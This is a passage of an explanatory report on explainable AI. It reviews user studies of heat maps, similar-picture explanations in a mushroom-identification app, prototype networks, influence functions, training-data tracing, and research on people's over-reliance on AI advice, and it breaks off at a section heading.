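*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included a group that saw no maps. The participants had experience with machine learning and worked on two tasks that developers often face.

In one task, participants chose between two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one of the networks on mislabelled pictures, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 practice pictures with both networks' predictions, then judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures. In the other task, a counterfactual simulation test, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's prediction.

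Some people saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Others saw an artificial map that the researchers designed to reveal the answer by highlighting pictures with the same answer in the same simple pattern. No real method is likely to be as helpful, so this map gives a rough upper limit on how much heat maps could help. The table shows the results for people who had maps throughout.

| | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
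|---|---|---|
| No map | 68% | 57% |
| SmoothGrad | 49% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 67% | 58% |
| Ideal map | 76% | 68% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The samples were small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so an improvement of 8 or 11 points with the ideal map could be real. The results also varied a lot. People who had seen SmoothGrad maps only during practice chose the better network 80 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who had them throughout. Even a map containing the answer didn't make the task easy, although the study can't establish that heat maps are useless.

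People's descriptions of the networks help to explain why. When choosing between networks, 42 per cent of those shown the ideal map mentioned that one network mistook other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps. These people had noticed the error but often failed to use that knowledge on individual pictures.

In the blur task, the maps seem to have distracted people. If a network had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring didn't change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83 per cent noticed this simple pattern, compared with 33 per cent of those with the ideal map and about 13 per cent of those with real ones. Some people with Grad-CAM maps came up with elaborate theories instead, for example that the network had trouble with vehicles at certain angles.

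### Looking for bias in face recognition

A buyer might hope to use heat maps to check whether a face-recognition system treats people with light and dark skin differently. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair network on a balanced set of artificial faces and two biased networks on unbalanced sets. In the training data for one biased network, every dark-skinned face looked straight at the camera, while light-skinned faces appeared at various angles. In the training data for the other, every light-skinned face looked straight ahead.

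Forty people compared heat maps from a fair and a biased network in 32 rounds. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. When dark-skinned faces had lacked variety in training, people picked the fair network 52.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When light-skinned faces had lacked variety, they picked the biased network 58.1 per cent of the time, which is significantly worse than guessing. Their confidence didn't reliably follow the networks' fairness either.

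The participants were ordinary users, and experts might do better. But the bias was a pattern in how the networks behaved across many faces at many angles, and a heat map covers only one face. As with lending decisions, a buyer could test for the bias directly by measuring each network's error rate on light-skinned and dark-skinned faces turned to the side.

### Validation instead of explanation

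Clinicians often say they want explanations. Medical professionals surveyed in *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) rated their trust in AI with explanations at 4.47 on average and their willingness to use it at 4.07. They also cared more about transparency than speed.

Results differ when surveys ask people to weigh explanations against other evidence. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and gave a questionnaire to 41. The professionals ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as factors in trusting a system, but still wanted explanations to support their own work. Patients may have similar priorities. In Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still* (2026), accuracy mattered more than anything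 else the survey asked about, and FDA approval significantly increased confidence.

The best-known argument for putting validation first is a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam on the "false hope" of explainable AI. They argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. Because a heat map shows only a location, people tend to assume that the model found what they would have looked for there. The map may also misrepresent how the model reached that particular decision, and a doctor at the bedside can't check. They conclude that trust should rest on thorough testing of the whole system, including on patients from other hospitals. They still consider explanations useful for developers and auditors examining a model.

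Medicine already accepts this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports the argument. If a model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in patients over 80, a hospital that broke down its errors by age would see the problem at once. A doctor who saw one heat map at a time would have to work out the pattern from a few coloured areas, and the clinicians in the experiment didn't manage to protect themselves from the model's errors that way.

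The best reply is that validation can miss faults that an explanation would reveal. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Priests visit people who are expected to die, so the model would do well in any test at a hospital with the same customs. If the visits became more or less common, its predictions could go wrong and doctors might treat patients too late or unnecessarily. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was a similar fault, since it would have improved a model's score in a test on past patients. Testing at another hospital doesn't always reveal such faults, as the COVID-19 networks showed.

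This is a convincing reason for experts to inspect a model before a hospital uses it, and again when medical practice changes. But Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that use of explanations, and it doesn't follow that every doctor should see a heat map for every patient.

Advocates of explanations at the bedside can point out that validation gives only an average, while a doctor has to decide about a particular patient. If a model is right about nine patients in ten, an explanation that helped the doctor recognise the tenth would be very valuable. Kayser and colleagues found a gain when the quality of heat maps and text matched that of the advice, which shows that this is possible. But they found no significant gain across all cases, and they could tell which explanations matched only because expert radiologists had checked both the advice and the explanations.

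For now, the burden of proof should be on the company that wants to add the heat map. The company should test doctors with and without the map, not just validate the model, because the map can change what doctors do with the model's predictions. It should report the results separately for cases where the model was wrong.

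## Similar pictures as explanations for mushroom pickers

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter et al., 2024) compared heat maps with two other kinds of explanation, and with no explanation, for people deciding whether a wild mushroom was safe to pick. A beginner can confuse the edible parasol with the death cap, and about 30 grams of death cap will kill a person.

Several apps identify mushrooms from photographs, but they are often wrong. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a study in the journal *npj Science of Food* that tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. Errors included identifying a mushroom as an apple. The best tool failed almost one time in seven, and the worst failed more than nine times in ten.

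### Three experiments with one app

Humer and colleagues used a real network in a fictional app called Forestly. They trained the network on several thousand mushroom pictures and deliberately left it weak enough to make mistakes. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, gave a percentage for each, and showed whether it was edible. It also gave an overall edibility score.

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes two earlier tests of the app by the same team. In the first, an online experiment with 410 people, participants received a general introduction to how the AI worked, explanations of its individual predictions, both, or neither. The explanations combined a Grad-CAM heat map with the most similar training picture for each likely species. They led to significantly more correct decisions, while the introduction had no significant effect.

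The second experiment took place at an art festival in Linz, Austria, in 2021. Visitors walked through an artificial forest with wood chips underfoot and recorded birdsong, and scanned codes on ten model mushrooms. Explanations again improved decisions among the 328 visitors whose data the researchers could use, but some of the first experiment's findings about trust did not recur.

Neither experiment could show whether the similar pictures or the heat maps had helped. Most festival visitors who talked to the researchers said they had looked mainly at the similar pictures, and many seemed to find the heat maps hard to use. The third experiment therefore separated the two and added a new form of explanation. It divided 501 online participants among four versions of the app.

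| Version | What it added to the predictions |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing (AI-only support) |
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar training picture for each likely species |
| Grad-CAM | A heat map of the photograph |
| Labelled concepts | Heat maps with names for what parts of the network respond to |

The researchers made the labelled concepts by finding the units of the network that mattered most for each prediction, naming the pattern each unit responds to, and showing where in the photograph the unit was active. For example, a user might see a highlighted patch labelled "gills".

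For each mushroom, participants judged whether it was edible and whether they would pick it. Nearest neighbours improved their decisions most. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) summarises the results more narrowly, reporting that examples helped people only to identify wrong advice and that heat maps had no significant effect.

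### When a picture gives a reason to doubt

The averages hide large differences between mushrooms. While choosing the photographs, Humer and colleagues noticed that some explanations made a prediction look sensible and others made it look suspicious, such as when a heat map highlighted only the background. They sorted the explanations into these two kinds and included some of each in the experiment.

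| | Explanation looks sensible | Explanation looks suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Encourages people to follow good advice | Puts people off good advice |
| AI is wrong | Hides the mistake | Exposes the mistake |

Explanations seemed to work best in the top left and bottom right of this table, much as Kayser and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

Suppose someone photographs a death cap and the app labels it a parasol. The app shows the most similar parasol from its training data, which has brown scales on its cap, while the cap in the user's photograph is smooth and greenish. The user can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about mushrooms or neural networks. A heat map highlighting the cap would look reasonable, because an expert would look there too.

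The experiment had 501 participants, but the evidence for this pattern is limited because only two of the mushrooms combined a wrong prediction with a suspicious set of neighbours. People who saw the neighbours did much better on those two, but two photographs are too few to show how often similar pictures will expose a mistake. The researchers had also picked the photographs by hand from hundreds, choosing species with dangerous or harmless lookalikes, so suspicious neighbours might accompany wrong predictions less often in ordinary use. The experiment also used a single network, and people might treat the pictures differently if the app were right more often.

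### How the network finds a neighbour

A network turns each photograph into a **vector**, a list of numbers, just before it gives its answer. In the standard version of the network that Forestly used, the vector has 2,048 numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. The software stores the vector of every training picture, computes the vector of the new one, and shows the training pictures whose vectors are closest to it.

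One common measure of closeness is **cosine similarity**, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose the new photograph has the vector (1, 2) and two training pictures have (2, 4) and (2, 1).

- For (2, 4), the top is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The lengths are √5 and √20, which multiply to 10, so the similarity is 1.0.
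- For (2, 1), the top is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both lengths are √5, which multiply to 5, so the similarity is 0.8.

The first picture is the nearest neighbour, with a perfect score, because its vector points in the same direction. If the software instead measured the straight-line distance between the vectors, the second picture would be the nearest neighbour, at a distance of √2, or 1.41, compared with √5, or 2.24, for the first. The network and the photographs are the same in both cases, and a user who sees only the chosen picture can't tell which measure the software used.

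The designer also decides which species the neighbours come from. Forestly showed one neighbour for each likely species. Another app might show several neighbours from only the top-ranked species, which would tend to confirm the prediction. *PCNN* (2023) tested this choice with 600 photographs of birds, half of which the AI had misclassified. Participants judged whether the AI was right about 30 of them. Some saw five neighbours from the species the AI had predicted, and others saw one from each of several likely species. The paper reports that the mixed selection improved people's accuracy. Showing a death cap as well as a parasol lets a user judge which one the mushroom resembles more, rather than only whether it looks like a parasol.

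### What a neighbour explains

Similar pictures may help people because they work like a field guide. A labelled photograph of a parasol would help a beginner whether or not the network had used it. *Responsibility* (2022) describes an experiment in which lay users guessed an image classifier's predictions using various explanations, including nearest neighbours. It calls the neighbours a strong baseline because they essentially told users the correct class, though "without any real basis in what the model learned".

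The mushroom experiments can't show whether the pictures helped by explaining the AI's decisions or by giving people information about mushrooms. Testing this would have required another group that saw an ordinary labelled photograph of each likely species, chosen without the network. If that group had done as well, the pictures would still have been worth putting in the app, but only as information about mushrooms.

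*Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that neighbours also reveal something about the model. Participants saw labelled images and predicted whether a classifier would get each one right, a form of forward simulation. Their predictions improved when they saw the image's nearest neighbours, as measured by the network's own features. The neighbours also seemed to change how participants themselves classified the image. That would be useful if the network were right, but it means that a person who checks the AI's answer against its neighbours may not be giving an independent opinion.

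Even neighbours found with the network's own vectors can be unfaithful explanations, because the final step may not use all the numbers equally. Suppose a network classifies a mushroom as edible if the second number in its vector is above 0.5 and ignores the first. A new mushroom has the vector (5, 1). The training picture at (5, 0) is only 1 unit away, but the network classifies it as poisonous. The picture at (0, 1) is 5 units away but gets the same score as the new mushroom. The nearest picture matches the new one only in the first number, which did not affect the decision.

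Users can't tell from the pictures why the software judged them similar. It might have matched two mushrooms because of their caps, their stems, the moss behind them or the lighting, and people will probably credit whatever similarity they notice first. One remedy is to draw links between the parts of the two images that the software matched. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) compared explanations of this kind with similar pictures shown without links, asking people to accept or reject the AI's label for each image. It found that the links improved the accuracy of people and AI together. The links show which parts matched, but a link between two caps doesn't show whether their colour or their shape made them match.

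Examples from other fields raise a privacy problem that mushroom photographs don't. The refused loan applicant at the start of this report could learn a good deal from the files of three past applicants, but those people gave their incomes and debts to the lender, not to her. Removing their names may not be enough, because an unusual job and a postcode can identify someone. A lender could make the details less exact or invent a typical applicant, but then she couldn't check that the case was real.

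### Prototypes inside the model

Nearest neighbours are a post hoc explanation, because the software looks for them after the network has given its answer. Rudin and her colleagues designed a network called ProtoPNet, with the slogan "this looks like that", which produces its answer by comparing the picture with training examples.

During training, the network learns a set of **prototypes** for each class, each of which is the vector of a small patch from a real training image. For a species of bird, one prototype might be a patch of a certain bird's head and another a patch of its wing. To classify a new photograph, the network compares every part of it with every prototype and keeps the best match for each. It converts the distance *d* between the two vectors into a similarity score:

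similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7 and a distance of 0.1 gives 4.6. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. If a photograph has a similarity of 4.6 to a species' head prototype and 0.7 to its wing prototype, and both weights are 1, that species scores 5.3. The network predicts the species with the highest score.

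A person can follow this last step completely, as with the points in a loan formula. But the distances come from the many layers below, which nobody can read, so ProtoPNet is only partly a transparent model. A person may see that a patch of the new bird scored 4.6 for similarity to the head of a bird in the training pictures, but not why the network gave that score.

People often don't see the similarity that a network finds between two pictures. *HIVE* (2021), a set of tests of visual explanations on people, found this gap with prototype models. A network may match two patches on a texture that a person barely notices, so "this looks like that" can be true of the network's vectors even when the patches look different to the person.

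*HIVE* also asked participants to pick the correct prediction out of four, using the explanation for each. On photographs of birds that the models had classified correctly, participants succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and 71.2 per cent with Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The explanations that were part of the model's calculation therefore helped these participants less than those added afterwards by a separate method. *HIVE* concluded that none of the methods was reliable enough to help people make decisions.

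### Training cases that changed the answer

The training cases that most resemble a new one are not necessarily those that most affected the prediction. The direct way to measure a case's effect would be to delete it, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of several thousand mushrooms would mean training several thousand networks.

**Influence functions**, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a training case *z* and a new case *t*, the influence is

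*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error on a case, and its gradient ∇*L* shows how that error would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. The term ∇*L*(*z*) describes how the training case pulls on those numbers, ∇*L*(*t*) describes how much the new prediction depends on them, and *H* measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold them in place. A negative influence means that the training case reduces the error on the new one. With *n* training cases, deleting *z* changes that error by about −*I*/*n*.

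For example, a model with a single internal number might predict the width of any mushroom's cap as 10 centimetres, the average of the 100 mushrooms it has seen. One of the 100 was 20 centimetres wide, and a new mushroom is 12. If the error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual widths, it is ½ × 2² = 2 for the new mushroom. The gradients are 10 − 12 = −2 for the new mushroom and 10 − 20 = −10 for the large one, and *H* is 1. The influence is therefore −(−2 × −10) = −20, and deleting the large mushroom should raise the error by 20/100, or 0.20. Recalculating the average without it gives 9.9 centimetres and an error of 2.21, so the actual increase is 0.21, close to the estimate.

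The large mushroom helped this prediction although it does not look much like the new one. A training mushroom exactly 10 centimetres wide is much more similar but has no influence, because its gradient is zero. For the same reason, the insurer that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed kept finding outliers among its most influential customers.

The formula assumes that training has settled at a stable minimum and that one case makes only a small difference. Both assumptions hold for the average of 100 mushrooms, but large neural networks often don't meet the first, so their influence scores can be far from the changes that retraining would produce. Researchers also have to approximate *H* for such networks, because it has a row and a column for every internal number and is therefore very large.

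### Matching a language model's text to its sources

Language models learn from too much text for anyone to retrain them repeatedly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead searches the training text for phrases from the model's answer and shows the user the passages that contain them. The training text runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The Allen Institute for AI offers the system with its OLMo language models.

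OLMoTrace is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. Like someone looking up a word in a dictionary, it can halve the remaining positions at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them by relevance.

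A match proves that the words were in the training data, which can help someone check a quotation or notice that a model has memorised a text. It doesn't show that the document caused the answer. If a model writes that the death cap is poisonous and the search finds that sentence on a hiking blog, the model would almost certainly have written the same thing without the blog, because thousands of other pages in the training data state the same fact. Showing a cause would require retraining the model without the document, or estimating the document's effect with something like an influence function.

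The search can also miss a text that mattered, because a source in different words produces no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this with computer code whose source was known. The researchers renamed the variables in pieces of code, which doesn't change how the code works, and tried to trace the pieces to their source. For pieces of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, since a piece that short seldom contains a renamed variable. For pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than HST on a 100-point measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. The new names had broken long matches into short fragments that many other documents shared.

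Only organisations that can search the training data can build a tool like this. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its OLMo models, but the companies behind the most widely used language models mostly keep theirs secret, so outsiders cannot check what those models learned from.

### Examples against feature importance

Other experiments comparing similar cases with feature importance have had conflicting results. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), which used ordinary photographs, agrees with the mushroom study. Lay users working with an AI generally did no better with heat maps than with three nearest neighbours. The researchers repeated the test with 11 machine learning experts, who each judged 30 images, some altered to fool the network. The six experts who saw neighbours did much better than the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps. The sample is tiny, but the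 result suggests that knowing how heat maps work doesn't make up for the information they leave out.

Chen, Liao and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 26 people to think aloud while making one kind of decision from a table of data and another from text. With feature importance, participants did no better than they had without AI, and they over-relied on wrong predictions. With examples, they over-relied less and outperformed both the AI and unaided people.

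The recordings suggest that people tended to overrule the AI when they already had a strong opinion about the answer, when the explanation included something that discredited the prediction, or when they recognised a kind of case that AI handles badly. Feature importance made a strong prior opinion less likely, because it directed people to the model's reasons before they had formed a view. Examples left them freer to reach their own conclusion and gave them new information to reason from.

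The examples in this study also contained more information than Forestly's pictures. Participants saw two similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. If the AI had been wrong about one of them, this clearly warned participants that it might be wrong about the present case too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the AI's past mistakes, which a designer could show next to any kind of explanation.

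Casolin and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 274 people, and found no such benefit. They compared feature importance, examples, and both together with AI-only support, and none of the three improved people's reliance on the AI. People relied more on wrong advice in the two versions that included examples, even though examples appeared to make the predictions easier to interpret.

Their way of measuring reliance is stricter than most. Each person makes a decision alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. This yields two scores:

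- reliance on the AI = wrong answers corrected after good advice / wrong answers followed by good advice
- self-reliance = right answers kept despite bad advice / right answers followed by bad advice

If a person starts with the wrong answer and gets good advice 10 times, and switches 6 of those times, her reliance on the AI is 0.6. If she starts with the right answer and gets bad advice 5 times, and keeps her answer twice, her self-reliance is 0.4. If an experiment recorded only final decisions, researchers would also blame the AI for mistakes she would have made alone. The experiment with radiologists who saw marked regions or typical cases had this problem.

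The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Chen and colleagues' participants were highly educated, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI. They also thought aloud, which probably made them study the examples, as it may have done in the experiment on plates of food. Most users of an app will be more like Casolin and colleagues' participants, who did not have to justify each decision aloud.

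Earlier results on whether examples help people use an AI's advice are inconclusive. Wang and Yin (2021) found feature importance better than examples at helping people rely on an AI appropriately, while a clinical study by Du and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted the advice. In the diabetes experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, examples persuaded people to follow advice without improving their decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the available experiments and found no significant average benefit from adding examples to an AI's prediction.

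Similar pictures seem most useful when an ordinary person can compare them with the case at hand and see a relevant difference, such as a scaly cap instead of a smooth one. Relevant differences between two insulin records or two loan files are less obvious, but Chen and colleagues succeeded with a table of data, so this isn't a firm rule.

Bad examples can mislead people even when comparison is easy. Casolin and colleagues describe a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, where examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have used the examples to decide quickly whether to trust the AI, instead of comparing them with the bird. A mushroom picker could make the same mistake in the more dangerous direction and accept "parasol" because the app found a convincing picture of one.

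## Results pooled across studies, and what reduces over-reliance

Experiments have disagreed so often about whether explanations improve decisions that no single one can settle the question. A meta-analysis combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise results. Haag's meta-analysis combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment compared people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had no help, people who saw only the prediction, or both groups.

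### The average effect of an explanation

The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted their results to a common scale, the **standardised mean difference**:

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. Suppose people with AI support but no explanations get 70 per cent of decisions right on average, those who also see explanations get 75 per cent, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The standardised mean difference is then 5/10, or 0.5.

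| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explanations against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Same, feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Same, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

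If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, people helped by AI with explanations are about 5 points more accurate than people with no help. Most of that gain comes from the AI's prediction, and only about 1 point comes from the explanations.

Even that point is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Without the four studies at high risk, the average falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

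The differences between explanation types in the table, including the apparent advantage of feature importance, could easily be due to chance. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a larger benefit than the one for feature importance. Haag also counted anchor rules as counterfactuals, so the analysis has no separate result for rules. Few of the experiments used transparent models.

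The analysis covers only classification tasks, such as approving or refusing a loan, and measures only accuracy. Haag left out simulation tests, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people understand a model. It also doesn't show whether people decided faster or learned anything they could use later.

A small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that people used the explanations well. Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, on a yes-or-no question. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change. An explanation that merely persuades people will therefore look helpful in any experiment with an accurate enough AI.

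### Judging the AI and judging the image

Averaging across studies also hides the tasks on which explanations work. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared people with and without maps, 55 per cent found a benefit, 70 per cent found no effect and 30 per cent found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one experiment could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They show that results vary, but not how large the benefits were.

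Whether saliency maps helped depended more on the task than on the quality or style of the map. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI, and most consistently when people had to notice that it was relying on something it shouldn't. They rarely helped people who had to judge the image itself, whether an everyday photograph or a medical scan.

Müller attributes this to the information in a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that the network used. An engineer needs this information to check whether a network is relying on the caption instead of the picture. A radiologist has usually already noticed a faint shadow and needs to know what it is. Highlighting the shadow doesn't make it less ambiguous, and may suggest that something must be wrong there. In one medical experiment, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

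The benefit of maps also depended on whether the AI's prediction was right. People judging the AI, as a developer would, generally benefited more when the prediction was wrong, because a strange map could expose the fault, but people judging the image, as a doctor would, benefited only when the prediction was right.

Even among tasks that involve judging the AI, saliency maps help with some and not others. Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which people had to predict a network's answer. The maps helped when the network had a bias, and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong.

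Saliency maps also helped people learn to classify images. In two experiments, beginners practised telling similar categories apart, and those who saw maps as feedback did better in a later test. Beginners, unlike experienced radiologists, often don't know where to look, and a map can show them.

The evidence behind this review is uneven. Müller set no minimum standard of quality for the studies, and only 53 per cent of the experiments reported statistical tests. About half of the publications were papers promoting a new technique, with an experiment added. The benefit for finding bias has the most support but is limited. In two experiments, people shown saliency maps became less willing to recommend a biased network but didn't reject it completely. In the later face-recognition experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, people shown heat maps couldn't identify the biased network at all.

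### Why people follow wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that early experiments made explanations look better than they were, because the AI was usually much more accurate than the people using it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI and its explanations 75 per cent. Anything that made people copy the AI more often would have raised their score, and using the AI alone would have raised accuracy further.

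Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each version had about 100 participants per task.

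On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89 per cent, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When the most influential words were also highlighted, they scored 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

These averages don't show that explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because people with explanations did slightly better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to a human reader, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have become wary of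 the AI.

The researchers also showed people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only if a person can work out the right answer without it. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent still found the AI useful in this version when a researcher had chosen the highlighted passages, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the AI's confidence.

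Explanations may cause over-reliance by making people trust the AI more, but their effect on trust seems to be small. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4 per cent (0.19 squared) of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the correlation doesn't show whether that trust was warranted. People can also follow advice without trusting it much, for instance when they are in a hurry.

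Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Other researchers instead attribute over-reliance to mental shortcuts, such as fixing on the AI's answer before thinking about the case.

Suppose a worker earns 10p for each right answer, and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking catches every mistake, it earns her an extra 2p per question on average. If she values her time at 3p a minute, a 50-second check costs her 2.5p, so she is better off accepting the AI's answer. A 10-second check costs only 0.5p and is worth doing. If the pay doubles, even the 50-second check is worthwhile.

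This could explain why so many experiments have found no benefit. If the AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking the paragraph may take as much effort as reading the passage. People who don't want to read the passage then won't check the explanation either.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the explanation was much easier than solving a hard maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance further, and so did higher pay for right answers. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

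Mazes suit the theory unusually well because a person can trace a proposed route with a finger and see whether it reaches the exit. A SHAP chart may be just as quick to read, but it doesn't help a loan officer check whether an applicant will repay. The brain scan annotations that pointed to visible bleeding are more like a maze route, and so are the photographs that let mushroom pickers compare two caps.

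An explanation can help people check an answer without being faithful to how the AI reached it. In a maze, for example, a route that reaches the exit is correct even if the AI found it by luck. That may be enough for someone who only needs the right answer, but an engineer who wants to know how the AI works would learn little from the route.

### Making people decide first

If people don't check an AI's advice, a designer can try to make them think before they accept it. Researchers call such measures **cognitive forcing**. Buçinca led an experiment, published in 2021, on three of them. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's.

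Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but that people liked them less. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. They also followed correct advice less often, which offset some of the benefit.

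Deciding first also seemed to help in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where it removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people distinguish good advice from bad. They list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion as helpful, and feature importance, examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Each of these conclusions is based on only one to three experiments. Experienced professionals might also respond differently, since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

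In 20 of the experiments, people in at least some conditions made a decision before they saw the AI's advice. Casolin and colleagues also measured reliance this way. Deciding first is one of the remedies for over-reliance, so these experiments may show less over-reliance than occurs when software displays its advice immediately.

People who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion may still not read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw feature importance as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

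In 45 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of those who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well, and it appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the AI.

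Participants did spend longer on the advice when it disagreed with their first choice, about twice as long as when it agreed. This fits the idea that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. But it also means that if a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person is unlikely to study the explanation that might reveal it.

Their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the advice to 72.3 per cent after it. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73 per cent, so people still did no better than if they had copied it.

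### Explanations and sources in language-model answers

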